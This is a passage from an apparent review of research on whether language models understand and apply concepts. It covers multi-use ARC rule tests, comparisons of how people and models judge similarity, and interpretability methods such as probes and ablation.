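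That conclusion depends on how strict the criterion is. If a model must answer all ten additional questions correctly, and its mistakes are independent, a pass rate of 0.40 corresponds to about 91% accuracy on each question (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). Occasional careless mistakes could therefore explain many of the failures, as with ConceptARC-100's ten grids per task. The share also more than doubled with only four extra questions.

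People might fail the tasks too. The researchers respond to this worry with selected mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The ABAB poem is a convincing example, but examples don't show how often people would fail. Nobody appears to have published a study in which people did the same tasks. Even the LessWrong critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and considers the results some evidence that models generalize poorly.

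Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can explain principles perfectly but can't follow them reliably. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe or want. In the most extreme case, a Llama model recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but applied this knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. The researchers recovered part of the missing accuracy, so a model that fails to apply a concept may have more of the ability than its first score suggests.

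### Five uses of one ARC rule

*PotARCin* brings this approach to newer models and to concepts they have to work out for themselves. Beger and colleagues replaced the dictionary concepts with the rules of ARC tasks. A model sees the usual demonstrations, then has to use the rule in five ways. Here is what each might involve for the stripe task, where the rule is to keep the topmost stripe and erase the rest:

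| Use | What the model has to do | Example from the stripe task |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that applies the rule | Find the topmost stripe and set every other cell to black |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule | Reject a pair in which the lowest stripe remains |
| Constrained generation | Produce a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a cyan stripe above a blue one, then the cyan stripe alone |
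| Editing | Repair a faulty pair | Restore a red stripe that has turned green in the output |
| Inversion | Find an input that leads to a given output | Given a green stripe, add a red one below it |

The first four adapt the tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues used, and Beger and colleagues added the fifth, inversion. Computer programs score all five. For each task, a generator produces new pairs of grids and a verifier applies the correct rule to any input.

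The researchers tested five models twice on each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed. "Ordinary" is the standard ARC test, in which the model produces one output grid.

| Model | Ordinary | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
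| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

When a task counted as passed only if the model passed all five uses, models scored 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary accuracy. The ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude were nearly level on ordinary accuracy, but Gemini was about 20 points ahead when all five uses were required. Kimi had the lowest ordinary accuracy but matched Claude on the stricter measure.

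The five columns differ in difficulty. A program has to give the right output for hundreds of grids, and a model passes classification only if it judges all five pairs correctly. For inversion, the model needs just one suitable input. It could even return the output grid unchanged in the stripe task, since a grid with a single stripe has nothing to erase. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often passed generation and inversion with the simplest possible examples, so high scores on these two uses may overstate the models' ability.

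When a model failed at definition on the public tasks, its program ran but produced at least one wrong grid in 84% of cases, so poor programming was not the main cause.

The models did much worse on P-ARC, the set of 50 new tasks that the team wrote by hand. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude, but the models passed all five uses on only 1% to 8% of the tasks. Definition was the hardest use for every model, with scores between 6% and 25%. A model can't pass all five uses more often than it passes the hardest one, so the low definition scores account for much of the drop from ordinary accuracy.

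### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Any solver that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when it has to succeed five times in a row. If it has an independent 80% chance of passing each use, it will pass all five on about 33% of tasks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if it understands every rule equally well. Multiplying GPT-5.4's accuracies on the five uses gives 34%.

GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 46.6% of tasks. All the models did better than multiplying their pass rates for the five uses would predict, by 7 to 19 points on the public tasks, because their successes tended to occur together on the easier tasks. If GPT-5.4's failures had overlapped completely, it would have passed all five uses on 73.6% of tasks, which was its score for definition, its weakest use. Its actual result lies between the multiplied rate and 73.6%, which alone does not show whether varied questions expose anything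 that repeated questions would miss.

Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses and repeated each use ten times. They then compared testing each of the five uses once with testing a single use five times. Testing the five different uses revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for testing a typical single use five times. The difference of 5.3 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5).

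Repetition alone exposed about four-fifths as many failures as varied questions did, so most of what the five-part test detected on these tasks was ordinary unreliability. The advantage of varied questions also depended heavily on one use, constrained generation. Without it, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment covered one model and 20 tasks. It excluded the tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first, which were the most likely to reveal a model that can use a rule in one way but not another.

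The models were also unreliable across the two full runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but it passed only 146 tasks in both. When the researchers gave it ten new sets of questions on the 20 selected tasks, it failed at least one set for 15 of them. But its programs for those tasks stayed correct on as many as 10,000 additional grids. It had written a general rule for each task and still made mistakes when it had to use the same rule in other ways.

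### Contradicting a correct program

Because the definitions are programs, the researchers could run them to see whether a model's other answers agreed with its own stated rule. They considered only programs that worked on the original demonstrations and test grids. On the public tasks, a model's other answers agreed with its program 99.1% of the time when they were right, but only 21.1% of the time when they were wrong. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have correctly written down.

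The contrast between 99.1% and 21.1% is less surprising than it looks, because a wrong answer always contradicts a correct program. A wrong answer can agree with the program only if the program has a flaw that the original grids did not reveal. In those cases the model consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, like the 5-8-5 learner.

It is more informative to ask how often a model with a correct program goes wrong at all. The published counts, combined for all five models, give these percentages of wrong answers:

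| Use | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair of grids | 7% | 19% |
| Constrained generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

On the public tasks, about 7% of all answers in these three uses were both wrong and in conflict with the model's own program. Such conflicts were more common on the new tasks, although only 128 of the models' programs for those tasks met the standard for inclusion.

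A model that had the rule could still contradict itself. Because the conversations were separate, it had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. It also had to apply the rule itself, whereas a computer ran the program. GPT-4 had a similar problem with shuffled alphabets. It could write a general procedure but could not reliably carry it out without a tool.

Classification errors are harder to explain this way because the model does not have to draw a grid. The faulty pairs that models accepted most often were wrong answers people had given to the same tasks. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of these on the public tasks and 47% on the new ones, while MiniMax accepted 31% and 71%. Some of these pairs may not be wrong, since an ARC task can have several valid rules and a person's "error" may follow one of them. Others may contain a small slip that is easy to overlook.

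### More reasoning and a human comparison

Beger and colleagues ran most of the tests at low reasoning effort because testing five uses of every task is expensive, but they gave Claude a larger reasoning budget of up to 120,000 tokens. Without a reasoning budget, Claude passed all five uses on 21.8% of public tasks, down from 37.6%. The other models might also have scored higher with more reasoning, so these results are a poor guide to their best performance.

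The team ran no formal human study. They gave each new task to at least one team member who had not written it, and kept the task if at least one of these people produced the correct output. People could try more than once, and the team did not record how long they took. This check shows that the ordinary version of each task is solvable, but not how often people would succeed at the other four or five uses.

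People would also score lower if they had to pass every use of a concept. On the easier ConceptARC tasks, they solved 73% of the grids on their first attempt. If they had that same chance of passing each of five uses, independently, they would pass all five on only 21% of tasks. The real figure should be higher, because their successes would probably fall on the same tasks, as the models' did. A fair comparison would also have to let people state the rule in words, since most cannot write a program.

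## Comparing how people and models organise concepts

The tests described so far mostly mark answers as right or wrong, but many judgements about concepts have no right answer. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, though no rule makes it so. Psychologists use such judgements to work out how people organise their concepts, and researchers now ask language models to make them too. Two systems that label every bird correctly may differ in which birds they treat as typical and which other animals they treat as similar to birds.

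### Similarity, typicality and features

In an odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. The third item provides a context for comparing the others. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together when the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, which has more in common with milk. Over many sets of three, the more often people keep two items together, the more similar the items are.

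Typicality ratings measure how good an example of a category something is. In ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, an orange was a very typical fruit and a squash was much less typical.

Feature ratings measure how strongly something has a given property. In the Glasgow Norms, a published collection of word ratings, people gave "bicycle" 6.81 out of 7 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated the words further apart, at 7 and 2.96, while a much smaller model rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50.

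### Correlating two similarity structures

A model can match people on each feature separately and still relate whole concepts differently. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pasta and roses, which might both get high ratings for smell. People find pasta more similar to noodles than to roses, because pasta also looks and tastes like noodles. To compare how people and models relate concepts, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of concepts, once from a person's ratings and once from the model's, and correlate the two lists of distances.

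Here is an invented example with three items, rated from 0 to 5:

| Item | Person: smell | Person: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Noodles | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Roses | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The distance between two items is √[(difference in smell)² + (difference in taste)²]. For the person, pasta and roses are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The next table ranks the distances from smallest to largest:

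| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Noodles and roses | 4.2 | 2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each pair. With n = 3 pairs, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

The person and the model agree on the closest pair but not on the most distant one. A correlation of 1 would mean they rank all the distances in the same order. The correlation does not depend on the overall level of the ratings, so it would still be 0.5 if the model had rated every smell one point higher. Real studies use far more items, since three pairs allow only four possible values of ρ.

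### Sixty-six dimensions of everyday objects

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the odd-one-out task. The human choices came from an earlier project, which collected 4.7 million of them from 12,340 people who saw photographs of objects from a set of 1,854. Du's team gave the models the same sets of three objects, as pictures for Gemini and as names with short descriptions for ChatGPT-3.5.

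The researchers then used an algorithm that gives every object a score of zero or more on a set of dimensions and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The researchers did not specify what the dimensions mean. They kept 66 for each model, the same number as for people, and named each one by looking at the objects that scored highest on it. An almond, for example, scores high mainly on a food dimension, and a satellite on dimensions for electronics and flying.

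| Result | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions place in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate strongly with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices correctly. Perfect prediction is impossible because people disagree about many sets of three, and the models don't always repeat their own answers. The first row measures how orderly each system's choices are, so a system that grouped objects consistently but very differently from people could also score well. The last row is better evidence of similarity to people.

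The human dimensions included "red", "white", "black" and "tubular", which had no clear counterpart in the models. The models tended to make finer distinctions between kinds of thing. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for livestock and wild animals.

Some of this difference comes from the input. ChatGPT-3.5 was given descriptions of kinds of object, which often leave out the colour of the particular object in the photograph. When Du and colleagues used descriptions of the images themselves, the language model's choices became more like people's. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black.

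*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of Llama 3 70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The accuracy of the predictions stayed below about 68%, the highest possible given how often people disagree with each other.

### Emotions, senses and movements

Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 features. Six features concern the senses and five concern movements of parts of the body. The other seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is, do not refer directly to either. A rater might have to say how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the torso. The researchers ran each model four times, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

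They first measured how well the ratings of two individual people agreed, then how well a model's ratings agreed with one person's. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
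| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The similarity structures showed much the same pattern, with the closest match for non-sensory features. Xu and colleagues suggest that text describes movements less often than other features, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Their results partly support the objection that text alone cannot connect words to the world, but also suggest that text contains much information about emotion and concreteness.

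GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to vision. How closely a feature related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Training on images may have helped, but the models also differed in other ways that their developers have not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test, so a model can apparently reach that level without images.

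### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recover both the boundaries of human categories and the differences between their members. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology studies of the 1970s. They examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, rather than asking the models questions. They could therefore test only models with accessible embeddings, but these still numbered more than 40.

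The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each model's embeddings into groups. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model scored above chance, and the average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

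To test typicality, the researchers measured how closely the embedding of each item, such as "robin", matched that of its category, "bird", and correlated the results with human typicality ratings. BERT's correlation was 0.38, but most models built to continue text, the design behind today's chatbots, scored below 0.15. Their embeddings separated birds from furniture but barely separated typical birds from unusual ones.

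The same models might still judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin if asked. Du and colleagues found that the similarity structure from the answers of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, correlated at 0.70 with people's, but the structure from its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1 the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Embeddings can therefore understate how human some models' judgements are.

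### The trade-off between compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between people and models as a trade-off. Categories save effort because one word, "bird", covers thousands of species. But a broad category loses detail, since it treats a robin and an ostrich alike. The researchers score a set of categories by adding the two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × D

X is the set of items and C is their division into groups. I(X; C) is the complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets how much that loss of detail counts. A lower L means a more efficient set of categories. For N items in groups of size n₁, n₂ and so on, the complexity is:

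I(X; C) = log₂N − (1/N) × [n₁log₂n₁ + n₂log₂n₂ + …]

As an invented example, place four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a trout at 5 and a salmon at 6. With β = 1, the scores are:

| Groups | Complexity | Spread (D) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Birds and fish | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two groups give the best score. If we add a penguin at 4, close to the fish because it swims, putting it with the fish gives an L of about 1.5, while putting it with the birds gives 2.8, so the human category is worse by this measure. But someone who knows that a penguin is a bird can predict that it has feathers and lays eggs on land, which can't be inferred from its position on the line.

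The groups that k-means formed from the models' embeddings all had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people's concepts are less efficient but support flexible reasoning.

The calculation does not establish that much. Part of the models' advantage comes from the method, because k-means chooses groups to keep the spread small and people did not form their categories for that purpose. The researchers also did not test whether people's less compact categories made their reasoning more flexible, and they found no correlation between a model's L and its score on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions. The typicality result is easier to interpret because it compares the embeddings directly with human ratings.

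### Whether the structure holds across tasks

If a model has a stable concept of a lizard, the measured similarity between a lizard and a snake should not depend much on how researchers ask about it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. It estimated similarities from lists of features, from choices of which of two items was more like a third, and from direct ratings of pairs on a seven-point scale. The human feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and the other human judgements came from people in the United States.

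For each task, the researchers placed the 30 items on a map where similar items are close together. They then compared the maps using a Procrustes correlation, which rotates and rescales one map to fit another. Its square gives the share of the variation in one map's distances that the other accounts for:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices | 96% | 72% |
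| Feature lists and direct ratings | 84% | Less than half |
| Choices and direct ratings | 72% | Less than half |

GPT-3's feature lists alone would have made it look very human, since they accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may lack a stable conceptual core because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text. But both of the weakest comparisons were due to its direct ratings, so GPT-3 may have had trouble using a seven-point scale, which would be a failure of performance. Asking some of the models to reason step by step made their structures more human, but no model became as consistent across tasks as people are.

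Newer studies cover many more models but rarely repeat this comparison. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 open-weight models about 35,000 similarity choices each, using 128 everyday objects. Further training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a human-like structure. Larger models also tended to be more human-like, but size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other differences. Training on images did not help overall, although it appeared to help with visual features in the study by Xu and colleagues. Few of the 77 models had such training, so this result is only weak evidence against a benefit.

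Because Studdiford and colleagues used only one kind of task, their results cannot show whether newer models have overcome GPT-3's inconsistency. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agreement with people still depends on what researchers ask:

- *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared judgements of sentences. In one experiment, GPT's similarity structure correlated with people's at anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.85, depending on the kind of sentence.
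- *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) compared networks of associations, definitions and category relations. People kept the three kinds of knowledge distinct, while some models replaced category relations with associations. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, models were likely to answer with something like "table".

### What agreement proves

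A human-like similarity structure is not enough for understanding, because very simple systems have one too. FastText gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. It cannot answer a question or apply a concept to a new case, yet Studdiford and colleagues found that its similarity structure was notably close to people's. Shani and colleagues found that two similar systems, Word2Vec and GloVe, recovered human categories about as well as modern language models.

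Models with higher benchmark scores generally organised concepts in a more human-like way, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open-weight models that score far lower on benchmarks. Evidence that a model organises concepts as people do therefore can't replace evidence that it uses them well, or vice versa.

Models may also reproduce human judgements by predicting what people would say. When Xu and colleagues asked how much "you" experience things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them instead. Someone born without a sense of smell could answer that question correctly for roses after hearing people talk about them. The published ratings might also have been in the models' training data, although models that had memorised them should have done well on movement too.

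People's disagreements with one another also make the comparison harder. On pleasantness, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than those people agreed with each other. A model could do this without being more human than people if each person's ratings combine a shared view with some personal variation, and the model gives only the shared view. For example, if two people's ratings correlate at 0.49 and everyone varies to the same degree, each person's ratings will correlate at 0.70 (√0.49) with the shared view.

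*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) measures this variation directly by turning the words that each person associates with a concept into a list of numbers, then comparing every person with every other. For morally and socially sensitive concepts, it also adds a language model and checks whether the model's distance from people is unusual compared with their distances from one another. Even a model that was close to most people might represent only the shared view, matching the average person's concept of justice without showing how much people's concepts of it differ.

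### Testing structure and use in the same model

The most useful evidence would come from testing both how a model organizes a set of concepts and how well it uses them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) provides some of this evidence. It repeated two psychological experiments with 21 language models, asking them to list the properties of abstract concepts. When people do this, they often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts, or tie them to such experiences. It also found internal features related to these experiences in Google's Gemma models, so those models may have relevant information that they do not use when they describe a concept.

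Listing a concept's properties is still a limited use of the concept, much closer to defining it than to applying it. Studdiford and colleagues likewise caution that similarity choices capture only part of what a model knows, and call for tests of how models use that knowledge in open-ended reasoning. No published study appears to measure a model's similarity structure and then test whether that structure predicts the model's mistakes with the same concepts.

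Such a study could start where a model organises concepts differently from people. If a model places bats among the birds, researchers could ask it whether bats lay eggs, or have it choose an animal to test a medicine meant for mammals. Mistakes that follow from grouping bats with birds would be evidence that this grouping affects how the model uses the concept. If the model answered correctly, its similarity judgements would be a poor guide to what it can do with the concept.

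## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can record the numbers inside a model while it processes a text, although nobody can read the model's reasons from its weights. They can also change some of those numbers and run the model again to see whether its answer changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models.

### Hidden states and probes

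A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. The list at a particular layer is called a hidden state. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose list may at first include features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appeared earlier in the text, later layers may drop the animal features.

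A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models spread many properties over the same numbers. Researchers often look instead for a direction, which is a fixed way of combining the numbers. They can find one by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. For a probe of "inside", they would collect hidden states from many puzzles, label each one according to whether the puzzle involves containment, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates:

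score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are the numbers in the hidden state, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means the property is present. If a hidden state had only two numbers, a probe with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1 would give the state (3, 1) a score of 4 and the state (1, 2) a score of −1, so it would classify only the first as involving containment.

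*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested, for example, whether a layer contained information about grammatical categories or sentence length, and they produced an extensive catalogue of what models' hidden states contain.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than the property its designers intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories. If the hidden states record which word the model is processing, the probe can learn which words are nouns, even if the model has no general representation of nouns. Similarly, a probe for "inside" might respond to rectangles if most of the containment puzzles include one.

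The model may also not use the information that a probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which probes accurately read properties that the model did not need for its task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer. The probe recovered the right answer from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

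Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A program that simulates the atmosphere may have no variable for jet streams, but a suitable classifier could find them in the numbers it computes. Few people would conclude that the program understands jet streams.

### Changing a hidden state

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) and compare the model's behaviour before and after.

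*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, treats a statement as true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

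An intervention is more convincing when it produces a specific change that researchers predicted. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. A player who traps the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

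Beckmann and Queloz describe how two teams looked for a representation of the board inside the model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many errors, while more complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried linear probes that labeled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these were almost perfect.

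Both teams also altered the model's record of the board, for example by flipping a disc from black to white. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it must have been using this record to choose its moves. Near the end of a game it seemed to rely on the record less, perhaps because simpler rules were enough when few empty squares remained.

### How models group the ConceptARC tasks

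Mondorf and colleagues examined models' hidden states to see which ConceptARC-100 tasks the models represent as similar. Each task combines a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects and an action that changes them, and is labelled by all three as well as by concept. The team recorded the hidden state at the end of the third demonstration, when the model has enough examples to infer the rule. They repeated this with eight different sets of demonstrations per task and averaged the results to reduce the influence of particular grids.

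They then calculated a separation score for each kind of label. It is the probability that a task is closer to another task with the same label than to a task with a different label:

P[d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ)]

Here hᵢ is the averaged hidden state for the first task, hⱼ is the state for a task that shares its label, hₖ is the state for a task that doesn't, and d is a distance based on the angle between two states. Chance would give a score of 50%, and a score of 100% would mean that the first task is always closer to the task that shares its label than to the one that doesn't.

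Suppose one task recolours the objects inside a rectangle, a second recolours the objects above a line, and a third removes the objects inside a rectangle. The first task should be closer to the second if the model groups tasks by action, but closer to the third if it groups them by the benchmark's concepts, because the first and third are both about Inside and Outside.

The table gives the separation scores, in per cent, for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 39, where grouping by action was strongest, and for VARC, the small network that the team trained from scratch. VARC learns a list of numbers for each task.

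| Label | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Concept | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Selector | 57.7 | 54.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B grouped tasks mainly by layout in its early layers. Grouping by action rose from 61.6% at the start to 73.4% at layer 39, and it was stronger than grouping by concept in every layer. Other models, including Gemma-4-31B, showed similar trends.

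To check whether tasks with the same action were grouped together just because they look alike, the researchers compared only tasks with the same family of layouts and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, the score for action fell only to 71.6%. When they calculated the score from the visual measurements instead of the hidden states, it was about 60%. The visual features they measured therefore account for little of the grouping.

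### Different abstractions or missing ones

One reading of these results is that the models have real abstractions that differ from those of the benchmark's designers. The models grouped tasks by general operations (recolouring, removing and moving) across different scenes and rules. Mondorf and colleagues favour this reading, concluding that models form shared abstractions of transformations that do not simply reproduce the benchmark's concepts.

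A less favourable reading is that the models lack the human concepts. In a task about Inside and Outside, the selector makes containment matter, and Qwen3.5-27B scored only 57.7% for selectors. Its higher score for concepts is weak evidence against this reading, because half of the 16 concepts, including Count and Extend To Boundary, are defined mainly by what happens to the objects. A model that grouped tasks only by action would probably still score above 50% for concepts.

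The separation score can't show which reading is right, because it compares whole hidden states. A model could represent containment along one direction among thousands and use it reliably, with little effect on the overall distances. The two kinds of grouping can also coexist. In VARC, tasks that involve extending the edges of objects formed one cluster, but within it the tasks about objects inside a region were separate from those about objects outside. Qwen3.5-27B also solved 58% of the test grids for Inside and Outside, which would be difficult without some way of telling the two apart. The hidden states were recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, so the model may work out later which objects to select.

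It is also unclear whether people would group the tasks by concept. The annotator who identified the intended concept for nearly every task chose from a list of the 16 concept names. Someone sorting the puzzles without that list might well put all the recolouring tasks together.

Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have found only a correlation between these groupings and the models' behaviour, and have not established that a model relies on the groupings when it solves a task. To test this, they suggest moving a task's hidden state towards the cluster for a different action and checking whether the model then performs that action.

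*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) supports this caveat. It studied how language models pick up a relation, such as "opposite", from examples in a prompt. The components that contributed most to the right answers were largely different from those that represented the relation the same way across question formats and languages. A model can therefore form an abstract representation of a relation but solve the task mainly by other means.

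Sometimes researchers find no abstract representation of a concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* defines an abstract representation as one that stays the same however the concept is presented. The models it studied had no such representation of "previous" or "next", and the paper links this absence to their trouble with letter-string analogies. The absence would help explain why a model can apply "next" in the ordinary alphabet but not in a shuffled one.

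### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) starts from a theory of concepts, whereas the ConceptARC-100 analysis started from the labels of a benchmark. In 1998 the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out five conditions that anything must meet to be a concept, including that it must apply to things in the world, combine into more complex concepts, and act as a cause in the mind. Lovering and Pavlick turned most of these conditions into four unit tests, the programmers' term for small checks that each part of a program works.

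Researchers tested five image-recognition networks on pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
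| Grounding | Changing the shape, layout or outline in a picture changes the label to match | About 98% of labels correct |
| Reuse | A probe for "vertical" still works on combinations it was not trained on | Mostly passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
| Modularity | After researchers remove the layout from the hidden state, probes can still read shape and outline | Mostly passed |
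| Causality | After researchers remove the layout, the network confuses classes that differ only in layout | All five networks failed |

The networks passed the grounding test less easily when they could use colour as a shortcut. When 99% of the training pictures in each class shared a colour, networks pretrained on other images still labelled about 75% of differently coloured pictures correctly, compared with the 5.6% expected from guessing.

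The causality result is the most surprising. Removing layout information from the hidden state stopped the probe from detecting the layout, but the networks could still tell a dax from a class that differed only in layout. Lovering and Pavlick infer that the networks' labels depended on a part of the hidden state that the probes did not read.

This can happen, for example, if a network records the layout in two places and the probe reads one while the labels depend on the other. Deleting the record that the probe reads would then leave the labels unchanged.

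The removal method may also be at fault, since it deleted only the most prominent linear direction for each concept. When the researchers deleted more directions, the networks got worse at all the concepts, including those that should have been unaffected. Lovering and Pavlick therefore treat their tests as evaluating the network and the tools together, and say that a better removal method might change the result.

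### Recognizing a question about distance

In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) applied a similar approach to language models. They chose three geographical concepts: direction, distance and topology (whether one place borders another or lies within it). They used data on 506 electoral wards in England to generate questions such as whether one ward is west of another. They then trained linear probes to read from a model's hidden states which concept, or combination of concepts, a question was about.

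The probes were nearly perfect for the Llama and Qwen models. They did much worse on the Mistral models, even though all the models answered the questions with broadly similar success. These are results for five of the eight models, in per cent:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Multiple-choice questions correct | Yes/no question and its opposite both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.95 | 71.7 | 25.7 |
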